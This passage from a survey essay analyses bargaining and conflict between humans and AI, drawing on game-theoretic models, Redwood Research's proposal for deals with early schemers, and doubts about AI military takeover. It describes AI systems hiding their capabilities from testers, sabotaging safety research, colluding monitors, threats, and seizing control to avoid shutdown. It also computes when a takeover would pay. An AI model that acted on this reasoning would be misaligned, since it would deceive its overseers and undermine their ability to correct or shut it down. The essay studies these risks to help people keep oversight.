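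It may be hard to tell when a country has reached that point. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies to ruin, even though those companies cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the gains from trade. A parliament that left AI wealth alone to preserve those gains would look much like one that no longer dared to touch it. Regularly making small changes to the rules, such as a modest tax rise, could help people tell the difference while AI systems were still weak enough to overrule.

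## The view that people lose from peaceful bargains as AI grows more capable

Supporters of trade between people and AI mostly compare it with war, but a peace that both sides prefer to war could still leave people worse off than they were before AI existed. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that bargaining leads to this outcome once AI systems no longer need people and people can no longer do much harm to those systems. After that, people would keep their old standard of living only if the AI cared about them.

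### What a bargain guarantees

Neither side in a bargain has to accept less than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. People who hope for a lasting partnership with AI usually compare the bargain with life before AI instead. That life is their disagreement point only if they could go back to it if talks failed. They could not if the AI had meanwhile outbid them for land and energy, or could attack them.

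A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett's 2024 essay in favour of AI rights, describes an extreme case of this view. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, and people would rather pay than face the pandemic. As people had less left to give, the AI's offers could get worse until it offered them only a painless death in return for not resisting. Even that deal would be better for both sides than a fight.

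### Dividing one unit of resources

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. The outcome depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | People's share of the resources |
| s | How productive resources are in people's hands |
| κ | Capability: how much of its own goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without people |
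| α | Alignment: the weight the AI puts on people's payoff instead of its own goal |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if talks fail |
| γ | The fraction of its potential output that the AI loses if talks fail |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

If people receive a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises with x, but more and more slowly. The AI's output towards its own goal is κ(1 − x) if people receive enough to keep working, and θκ(1 − x) if they don't. The AI's overall payoff is (1 − α) times that output plus α times people's payoff.

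Before AI, people had all the resources, but the productivity of those resources, s, was only 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, people get the same payoff from a 0.2 share of the resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. They can therefore give up 80% of the world's resources and be no worse off.

If the AI doesn't care about people at all (α = 0), it gets θκ without them and κ(1 − x) if it gives them a share x that keeps them working. It therefore gains from any deal in which x is below 1 − θ. An AI that is half independent (θ = 0.5) would give up as much as half of the resources to keep people's help. At θ = 0.9 it would give up at most a tenth, but people need a fifth to maintain their old standard. Exchange alone can keep them at that standard only while θ is below 0.8, assuming that it takes no more than a fifth of the resources to keep them working. This limit doesn't depend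 on capability, because a more capable AI gets more both with and without people's help, in the same proportion.

Even when such a deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose θ is 0.5, people would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if talks failed, and a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep them working. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's solution that weights the two sides' gains by bargaining power, choosing the division that maximises (people's gain)^(1−p) × (AI's gain)^p. It gives these results:

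| Situation | People's share | People's payoff | AI's output, as a fraction of κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0.63 | – |
| Equal bargaining power (p = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Strong AI (p = 0.85) | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| AI with nearly all the bargaining power | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| No agreement | – | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The bargain with a strong AI is peaceful and efficient, meaning that no other division would be better for both sides. People would be right to sign it, since refusing would leave them with 0.32. But they end up well below 0.63, even though the AI would be half as productive without them.

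People can start losing long before the AI stops depending on them. Mohseni considers a hypothetical path where the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, with s fixed at 3. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches 0.67, but people fall below their old standard when θ is only about 0.34. Competition between AI systems for human partners would help, but could not raise people's share above 1 − θ.

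### Leverage from the power to do damage

If people could also damage the AI when talks fail, the most it would concede would rise from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. An AI that needed nobody would then leave people their fifth only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output. Suppose they can always destroy 3 units. That is 30% of what the AI could produce when κ is 10, which is enough, but 3% when κ is 100, which is too little.

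Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks in this way as AI improves, but whether it does depends on the kind of damage people can do. The ability to wreck one data centre matters less as more are built. A switch that could reliably shut them all down would put the same fraction of output at risk however capable the AI became. Mohseni is therefore assuming that people won't be able to build such a switch, or that a capable enough AI will find a way around it.

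Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think a self-preserving AI that was useful but too weak to take over might strike a deal with people, but would probably keep it only until it was strong enough. Similarly, two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that peace becomes unsafe if one finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty.

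Bengio and colleagues also compare AI to an invasive species, which doesn't need the native species and may crowd them out. A predator, by contrast, needs its prey and so has a reason not to hunt it to extinction. They think the invasive species is the better comparison because developers design AI to do what people do. The predator's restraint corresponds to a low θ and the nuclear stand-off to a high γ. They worry mainly that the AI will break the deal, whereas in Mohseni's model it can honour every deal while the terms get worse for people.

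Some very unequal partnerships in nature do last. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living organisms and still survive inside their hosts. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring a substitute for what they did. Farm animals are an example of controlled reproduction, and people would presumably not want to be in their position.

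### Whether people would stay useful

People who think humans will always have something to sell usually point to comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a tax lawyer pays an accountant to do work she could do faster herself. The economics writer Noah Smith applies it to AI in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, AI is five times as good a doctor as a person, but people still see the patients because the computing power is worth even more in electrical engineering. He argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it.

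Mohseni accepts that people may always add something, which in his model means only that θ stays below 1. What people add must also be worth more than what they need. If θ were 0.95, people would still have a comparative advantage, but it could earn them at most 5% of the resources, and in the example above they need 20%. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees that everyone who wants a job will have one, or that the job will pay enough to live on.

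Smith argues only that good jobs are possible. Like Salib and Goldstein, he accepts that the argument may fail if AI and people compete for energy, so he favours limits on the land and energy that data centres use. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and worries that AI might one day successfully demand to own its means of production. An AI seeking power through bargaining would have good reason to demand this ownership.

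Economic models give some support to the idea that people will become less useful. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that a firm may give AI a step that people could do more cheaply, because AI already does the steps next to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will remain valuable for a time for checking AI's work and for their judgement in unfamiliar situations, but calls this last advantage "strictly provisional."

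*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all useful work and computing power keeps growing. Computers end up doing some of every task that growth depends on. If only people did one of these tasks, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and growth would stall. Wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

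But total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AI. If they did, people could set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. He grants that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Even then, he argues, people's combined income from wages, land and similar resources would rise, because people own the land.

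The zone without AI gives people a disagreement point as good as life before AI (δ = 0). Mohseni agrees that people would be safe in that case, because an AI that leaves them alone takes nothing from them. Restrepo assumes that people's ownership of land is secure, while Mohseni's model allows an AI to take what people would need to walk away, or to outbid them for it. So whether people lose depends at least as much on keeping control of land and energy as on keeping their jobs.

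### How much the AI would have to care

Suppose the AI no longer needs people and they can't hurt it. Leaving them a fifth of the resources costs it 0.2κ in output towards its own goal and gives people a payoff of 0.63. The AI is better off doing this than keeping everything only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.2κ

α must be at least 0.76 when κ is 10, at least 0.97 when κ is 100, and at least about 0.997 when κ is 1,000. These minimums hold however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the first two rise to 0.84 and 0.98.

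An α of 0.97 depends on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs, as he points out, and doesn't mean that an AI behaves well 97% of the time. Only the rise towards 1 holds whatever units he picks. α rises because a more capable AI could do more for its own goal with the resources it leaves to people, so its concern for them has to outweigh a larger sacrifice.

The AI might also have learned to care about a measure that only partly tracks how people are doing, such as their satisfaction ratings. Mohseni shows that this weakens its alignment. If half the measure's weight is on people's real payoff and the other half is on something the bargain can't change, an AI with an α of 0.97 bargains like one with an α of 0.94.

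### Whether AI goals would be insatiable

The required alignment approaches 1 only if AI goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to people, grows without limit as capability grows. He draws partly on instrumental convergence, but the fact that more resources would be useful to an AI does not imply that their value to it keeps rising with its capability. Mohseni lists that as a further assumption. Many of the tasks people give AI systems, such as fixing a fault in a program, have an end point, though some, such as maximising a company's profits, do not.

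Mohseni solved his model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters, first with insatiable goals, whose value grows with capability, and then with bounded goals, whose value does not. Exchange alone kept people above their old standard in 37% of cases with either kind of goal. With insatiable goals, another 42% of cases needed an α of at least 0.9, and a handful needed more than the highest value he tested. With bounded goals, none needed 0.9. Among the cases where independence, bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the median α needed was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 with bounded ones. The percentages are not probabilities, because Mohseni chose the parameter ranges, but the comparison shows that the need for near-perfect alignment comes from insatiable goals. An AI with a bounded goal would still have to care about people to some extent.

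Economic growth might shrink the share of resources needed to support people. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while s rises from 5 to 50, people need only a fiftieth of the resources, and the minimum α stays at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point. An indifferent AI that neither needs nor fears people also has no reason to leave them even a small share, since it loses whatever it leaves them.

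Barnett argues that an AI with a bounded goal would have little reason to harm people. Mohseni agrees, as long as people care only about what they consume. If they also value being able to correct the AI, it has to care about them enough to accept correction. Suppose this control makes up half of what people value, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and can fully achieve its goal if left alone. To accept correction, the AI must then give people's interests a weight (α) of at least 0.5 if people with full control would correct it half the time, and at least 0.67 if they would always correct it. The threshold rises because the AI loses more by accepting more effective oversight.

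### Hidden capability and misaligned variants

People could avoid these bargains by stopping an AI before it became too strong, but they would need to know how capable it was. Mohseni shows why testing might not reveal this. Suppose people would stop any system they knew to be highly capable. If such a system gains 100 by continuing and loses 10 by hiding its ability, it will hide unless testers catch at least 90% of attempts. An aligned system that wants to continue has the same reason to hide, so catching a system hiding its ability does not show that it is misaligned. The result holds only if highly capable systems are fairly rare, because otherwise nobody would trust a low score.

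Mohseni's aligned AI cares how people fare but does not object to deceiving them. If training could make systems honest even when honesty put them at a disadvantage, test scores would again be informative. But researchers have already made language models deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities.

A well-aligned population of AI systems might not stay that way. Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of the resources they control, misaligned variants leave people nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. The misaligned variants then spread faster unless their expected loss from sanctions, such as fines, lost customers or retirement by their developer, is at least 20%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take half of the resources of each one caught, the expected loss is 25%, which is enough to stop them from spreading faster. If monitors catch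 only 30%, the expected loss is 15%, and the misaligned variants take over the population.

Misaligned systems are harder to catch if the monitors come from the same AI population, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. If detection starts at 50%, the tipping point is 1 − 0.2/0.25, or 20%. Misaligned systems die out if their share is below that and take over the population if it is above. Mohseni also simulated a population in which 80% of systems began with an α of at least 0.99. When the mix of variants stayed fixed, people on average fell below their old standard once AI was about 180 times as capable as at the start. With fast selection, this happened at about 7 times.

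This process depends on AI systems spreading by keeping resources, which they don't do when developers decide which models to copy. Developers can also retire a misaligned model altogether, a penalty so severe that catching a fifth of misaligned variants would be enough. The result applies better to AI systems that own property and pay for their own copies, which is a reason to be careful about giving AI systems both rights.

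### Which people would keep their leverage

The discussion so far has treated people as one party, but an AI could play suppliers off against each other. Suppose it needs electricians and can hire them from any of several identical groups. Each group would rather underbid the others than go without the work, so the price falls until the winner is no better off than without a deal. This happens however badly the AI needs electricians. Only people who control a chokepoint, something the AI can't get elsewhere, can charge what their help is worth. The electricians could create one by forming a union that covered them all.

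Mohseni considers a case in which an elite of 5% of the population controls the chips and other inputs that the AI depends on. The elite stays above its old standard without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. To do the same, everyone else needs an α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Much of this gap comes from two assumptions, that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment when θ is 0.5.

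Governments that control the supply of chips would therefore keep leverage over AI, but their citizens would not necessarily share it. Citizens might also lack leverage if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. They would then be bargaining with whoever controls the tool, and α would measure how much those people care about everyone else.

### Losing influence when no AI seeks it

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loss that involves no bargaining by AI. They argue that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thinking. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs staff and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice may weaken too. This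 could happen even if each institution followed its own incentives and every AI did what its operator asked.

In this account, AI doesn't seek power, so removing misaligned systems would not solve the problem. Mohseni's results about dependence are still relevant if the stronger party is an institution rather than an AI. He points to evidence that states that rely little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them.

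Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that he saw a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports disagreement about how serious the problem is.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such accounts each change reinforces the next and societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for or against AI based on what they think is coming, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. The resulting conflict could slow or reverse the trend, or cause a crisis before the technology does.

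Past societies have rarely accepted large losses quietly, which is a good reason to doubt that any transition would be smooth. But Mohseni's model suggests that the power of resistance depends on its timing. A general strike is a serious threat when θ is 0.3 and a much weaker one when it is 0.95. People might well resist hardest after unemployment had spread, when withholding their work would achieve little. If they react to the prospect of AI and not only to its effects, as Jedlička expects, they might act earlier, while a strike was still a serious threat.

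### Using leverage before it goes

Mohseni makes six recommendations for the period in which people still have leverage:

1. Track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people, as well as how capable the systems are.
2. Preserve people's ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails.
3. Build ways of binding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development.
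4. Don't make the decision to halt depend on capability alone, because that gives every capable system a reason to hide.
5. Make the expected sanction on a misaligned variant at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave to people, and draw monitors from outside the population they monitor.
6. When deciding who controls computing power, consider who would benefit from the leverage as well as whether the arrangement is safe.

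The first would be fairly easy to start. A government could ask chip factories and power companies each year which jobs they could not run without, and how long they could operate if those workers left. The second is harder to keep up, because each firm saves money by replacing its last human operators, while everyone loses leverage. The third depends on whether an AI can make a promise that still binds it after it becomes the stronger party.

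## The view that bargaining would break down because promises cannot be trusted

People who expect to lose from later bargains with AI have a reason to act beforehand. They could safely wait if they could trust a weak AI's promise to stay generous once it became strong. Some writers think no such promise would be credible, so people and AI might fight even though a peaceful deal would leave both better off. Their argument comes from the study of war between states.

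### Why anyone fights

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders would choose war. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them, and they could agree to the likely result without fighting.

Suppose people and an AI have one unit to divide, the winner of a war takes all of it, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning, war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to people. Both sides would prefer any division that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 to war. Such a division exists whatever the odds, because peace avoids the cost of fighting.

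An explanation of conflict between people and AI must therefore identify what stops them from reaching the deal. Incompatible goals, or the lack of a court with authority over both sides, are not enough. Fearon has two main answers. One side may have private information about its strength that it cannot convincingly reveal, or the two sides may face a commitment problem, where one will later have reason to break the deal. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but doubts that they explain many wars, because the parties can usually add a payment or take turns.

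### Strength that an AI cannot prove

Suppose people don't know whether the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.6, and think the two equally likely. A weak AI would accept 0.2, but a strong one would fight unless it got 0.5. If people offer 0.5, either kind accepts and people keep 0.5. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they face a war worth 0.3 to them. Offering 0.2 is therefore worth 0.55 to them on average, so they do so despite a 50% chance of war. They would offer 0.5 only if they thought the AI was more than 60% likely to be strong.

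A strong AI would like to tell people that it is strong, but a weak one would say the same to get a better offer. Fearon proves that in a similar game, where one side's cost of fighting is private, letting that side announce its cost changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war.

Proving a capability to an opponent can make that capability less useful. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew better than Russia how good the Japanese army had become, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that proved it could break into a power grid would likewise show engineers which vulnerability to fix.

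### Strength that is about to grow

Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides have full information. Suppose there is one unit to divide in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period gets both units. Each side still loses 0.1 units if they fight. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second.

If people fight now, they expect to get 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period the AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves people at most 0.2. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to them, so they fight.

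| Outcome | People get | AI gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| The best peace for people that the AI would keep | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| A peace both would prefer to war | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

The peace in the last row requires the AI to accept 0.6 in the second period, when it could get 0.8 by fighting. People can foresee this, so a promise to do so is worthless to them. Even the 1.2 is a generous estimate, because it assumes that people keep everything saved by avoiding a second-period war. If the AI set the terms, it could leave them with only what they would get by fighting in the second period, which is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace would be worth only 1 to them.

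*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to this mechanism. In each, power shifts too far and too fast for the rising side to compensate the declining one. In the two-period example, people fight only if the AI's chance of winning will rise above 0.8. The shift needed to cause war also depends on how much war destroys. Powell analyses an indefinite contest in which war destroys a fixed fraction of everything. If that fraction is a fifth, very patient people would fight to prevent a single jump of more than 25 percentage points in the AI's chance of winning. If war destroys half of everything, no jump is large enough to make them fight.

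The people in this example aren't afraid that the AI will attack them. Fearon points out that a declining side can attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Mohseni's model describes such a peace, so anyone who believed the model would have a reason to strike early. They would have this reason even if they understood the AI's motives, though an AI that cared enough about people would not push for the last 0.8.

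Fearon notes that a rising side may gain by limiting its own strength, because that can prevent an attack. If something capped the AI's second-period chance of winning at 0.7, the AI would accept 0.6 in that period and people could have 1.4 in total. Both sides would prefer this to war. A weak AI might therefore welcome a limit on its growth, as long as people were sure that it couldn't remove the limit later. It might also try to hide its growth, which would bring back the problem of private information.

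### Why AI could make both problems worse

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. Like his paper with Salib, it sets aside far more powerful systems. The AI side could be one system, many copies of one system, or a group of different systems that have learned to act together.

Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree about who would win a war. No formula converts a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there is no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Some weapons would also work on only one side. Nerve gas, for example, would not damage a data centre. This uncertainty would not cause a war if both sides came to the same estimate. Goldstein replies that people and AI may interpret evidence differently, and that people who think AI can only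 ever be a docile tool would put their own chance of winning at 100%. The first reason is less convincing than the second, because today's systems learned largely from human writing and may reason somewhat as people do.

His argument about shifting power is stronger. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers add data and computing power, and they may also improve one another. Reports in November 2026 that AI was greatly speeding up AI research suggest that such shifts could be fast. Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself. Fearon gives a human parallel from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The refusal may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted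 to avoid.

Goldstein adds a commitment problem that could make a war worse after it starts. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit their fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its fighting, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting its fighting only if it is more than 50% sure the other will do the same. Human enemies can rely on what Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous limits such as a river, a border or a ban on gas. But an AI might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for sparing theirs, and its data centres might stand inside human cities.

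Goldstein suggests reducing these risks by measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. He also favours the property and contract rights discussed earlier. More unusually, he proposes giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides could recognise a border. That might help contain a war, but an AI state with its own chips and power stations would depend less on people and so have less to lose by starting one.

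### A formal model of confrontation

A model from January 2026 asks when an AI would try to remove people's control over it. In Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI earns one unit of reward in every time step until people shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability q per step. It can end that risk by seizing control at a one-off cost C. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. A reward one step away counts for β times as much as a reward now. The AI compares two values:

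staying under control: 1 / (1 − β(1 − q))

seizing control: β / (1 − β) − C

It confronts people if the second is larger. The formulas give these results, where the last column is the cost at which the AI would be indifferent:

| Patience (β) | Chance of shutdown per step (q) | Value of staying | Value of seizing control, before the cost | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
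| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 99 | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

A patient AI would thus accept large losses to escape even a small risk of shutdown, while a very impatient one would not try. Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by confronting people, no stable peace is possible, because people would foresee this and shut it down first. Peace can last only if the AI would be worse off fighting, and he expects this to be true of an aligned system.

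This conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ended in shutdown, the AI in the first row, facing a cost of 1, would need about a 52% chance of success before an attempt was worth making. The second is that the chance of shutdown stays fixed even when people decide to trust the AI. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, the third row would apply. The AI would then lose a step's reward by seizing control and gain nothing, so peace would be stable.

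The conflict in this model also comes from the difficulty of making a promise. People could remove the AI's motive for conflict by guaranteeing never to switch it off, but the AI might not believe them, and they would be unwise to give that guarantee to a system that might be misaligned. They could lower the risk of shutdown without eliminating it, for example by promising to store a retired system instead of deleting it. That would help only if the system cared about running again later, since it can't finish its task while in storage.

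### When both sides commit first

Binding promises would solve many of these problems, but the ability to make them would also let each side commit to a greedy demand. In the earlier example with 100 units to divide and fallbacks of 20 for the AI and 40 for people, an AI that visibly bound itself to accept nothing below 59 got 59. People could do the same with a demand for 79, which would leave the AI with 21. Each side does best by committing first, so both have reason to hurry, a situation known as a commitment race.

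If each side commits before it learns that the other has done so, their demands add up to 138 and no deal is possible. Both sides get only their fallbacks and lose the 40 units they could have gained. Committing is still worth the risk for either side unless it thinks the other is at least 95% likely to commit. If both commit 95% of the time, neither can do better by committing more or less often, and they fail to reach a deal in about 90% of cases because both have committed.

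More modest demands collide less often. If the AI demands 50 and people demand 70, then by the same reasoning each side commits half the time, so they collide in 25% of cases. The AI then averages 35 and people average 55, compared with 40 and 60 if neither could commit. The game also has stable outcomes in which only one side commits, but it doesn't determine which side.

An AI could probably decide to commit faster than a parliament could, but a commitment gains it nothing until the other side has seen it and believes it. People would have reason to doubt a commitment from an AI whose developer can retrain it, and less reason to doubt one from an AI that had put its resources beyond their reach. People could announce in advance that they will reject any demand backed by such a commitment. That might discourage an AI from trying, but the announcement is also a commitment, and it could conflict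 with one the AI has already made.

### Offering deals to early systems

The AI in the two-period example can't be trusted because it will get stronger. An early misaligned AI may be in the opposite position, since its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making deals with such systems. A "schemer" is a misaligned AI that behaves strategically, for instance by sabotaging safety research when it thinks it can get away with it. The proposal covers systems with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor that shares their goals.

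Such a system could give people several things that they would find hard to get otherwise:

- evidence that it is misaligned, such as a demonstration of reasoning it can hide
- a list of the security holes it knows about
- the signals that its copies use to recognise and cover for one another
- honest work on safety research that it would otherwise sabotage
- a promise not to attempt a takeover

In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that served the AI's interests. The foundation could spend the money on a cause the AI favoured or on computing power the AI could use to work out what it valued, provided the spending did no harm. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its word.

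Both sides could gain because both have something to fear from a later AI. Suppose people have a 70% chance of keeping control of the future, or 80% with the early system's help. The system values control of resources and expects to end up with 1% of them if it refuses. People promise to give it 3% of the future's resources if they keep control. If it were sure they would keep the promise, it would expect to get 0.8 × 3% = 2.4%. It would accept as long as it thought people were more than about 42% likely to keep the promise.

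People can make up for some distrust with a larger offer. But if the AI thinks they are only 10% likely to pay, they would have to offer it more than 12.5% of the future's resources. If they paid, they would expect to keep less than 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%, which is what they could expect without a deal. If the AI trusted them any less, no offer would benefit both sides. The problem is worse with a more powerful AI. If it had a 40% chance of taking over and thought people were only 50% likely to pay, it would want more than 80% of the future's resources.

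Some AIs would be easier to satisfy because they care about something small or would see little value in a second galaxy once they had one. But the early system might prefer to help a later AI that shares its goals. Redwood Research thinks people usually have the advantage over the later AI, because they already exist and can negotiate openly, while the later AI can't yet agree to anything.

### Why an AI might not believe the offer

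These deals shift power from the AI to people. Once people have the AI's secrets and have retired it, they have little selfish reason to keep their promises. Redwood Research considers this the central difficulty.

An AI can't easily check that an offer is real. Its developer controls nearly everything it sees, can train false beliefs into it, and might invent the deal to find out whether it would confess. Forged bank records would look much like real ones. A developer could adopt an honesty policy, such as promising never to lie in conversations that carry a special marker and never using that marker in tests. Publishing the policy widely would help, because later systems would learn about it in training. But a developer that can give an AI false beliefs about money could also give it false beliefs about the policy. A ban on every kind of deception would prevent useful safety tests, so the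 policy would probably have to cover only offers and a few other subjects.

More capable systems might be harder to fool. An AI that did AI research would know a good deal about what its developer could fake. The systems people most need to trade with may therefore be better able to recognise a real offer, unless methods of implanting false beliefs improve just as quickly.

The AI is also at a disadvantage because by default it forgets the negotiation when the conversation ends, while people keep everything it told them. They could run the conversation a hundred times and use the version in which the AI revealed the most for the least in return. Redwood Research suggests that the developer promise to compensate the AI for this risk. The developer could also tell every system, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that discussing terms wouldn't reveal whether it was.

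A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and an agreement with one does not automatically change what the rest do. Redwood Research proposes putting a summary of the deal in later instructions or training the model on documents about it, but neither method is certain to work. How much this matters depends on what people want from the deal. A single copy can reveal a security hole, and an engineer can check it the same day. But a promise not to attempt a takeover is of little use unless nearly every copy with the opportunity keeps it, perhaps for years.

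Escrow makes both sides' promises easier to trust. People can delay payment until they have better tools for judging the AI's work, and the developer can't quietly spend the money in the meantime. The AI also has a reason to want people to remain in control, because otherwise there may be nobody to pay it. The foundation's trustees could sign contracts on the AI's behalf, since the law does not recognise an AI as a party. The AI would then need to trust the trustees more than the company. But Redwood Research expects that it would be hard to legally bind trustees to act on the AI's behalf, so a lot would depend on choosing people who cared about doing so.

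A company also has no authority to promise an AI system a share of the world's future resources, which it doesn't own. It could set aside $100 million of its own money, but a government might seize that. Promises of small payments that the company can make immediately are more believable. If it made them reliably, later systems would have a record to judge it by.

### Whether the offers give AI systems bargaining power

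Deals of this kind give an AI resources and human allies. Trustees with $1 billion to spend and a duty to advance an AI's interests could become an effective lobby. Keeping the money in escrow postpones this problem, and a ban on political spending would reduce it. However, an AI that could not use any of the money for decades would have less reason to believe it would ever benefit.

Payment can also reward the wrong behaviour. If a developer pays a system to stop sabotaging research, the developer is rewarding sabotage, while a system that never sabotaged anything gets nothing. Redwood Research suggests paying only systems that really are scheming and able to help. That would discourage false confessions, but it would favour misaligned systems over honest ones. Paying any system that reported a genuine security hole would avoid this, because an aligned system could earn the same reward.

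A developer with a reputation for paying what it promised would also be a better target for threats. Paying an AI system to reveal a security hole is trade, whereas paying it not to exploit the hole is closer to ransom. The two could be hard to tell apart, because a system that offers to reveal a hole may be hinting that it will exploit it if nobody pays. People could refuse any payment tied to a threat, but they would have to keep refusing even when the threat was serious and the price was low.

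People would still have the stronger position at first. An early system that turned down a deal would soon be obsolete, while its developer could make the same offer to another system or delay the next model. The system would also be able to sabotage research whether or not anyone offered to pay it. But it could demand more if rival developers bid for its help, or if its own developer came to rely on it to keep later systems in check. Haggling would make this worse, since the AI could infer from each improved offer how worried people were. A fixed offer, published before negotiations began, would reveal much less.

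## The view that influence would not add up to control

A developer that promises an AI system money still controls the servers the system runs on. Sceptics think nearly all the influence an AI could win would be like this, useful to the system but dependent on people who could withdraw it. They can accept that a system might want power and that people would often take its advice, but they deny that favours, contracts and trust would together leave people unable to remove it.

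### Why seizing military power would be hard

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, uses this kind of argument against stories in which a rogue AI overthrows governments by force. He takes seriously the recent cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and hacking companies, but doubts they are early steps towards a military takeover. To carry out such a takeover, an AI would have to want to seize power, be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and find people careless enough to let it. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight.

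The US military has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment has human operators, is physically secure and isn't connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones described as "AI-enabled" still have human pilots, and people have to launch them.

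An AI could therefore seize the arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it with machines an AI could run, and the military changes slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, likewise sees little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon.

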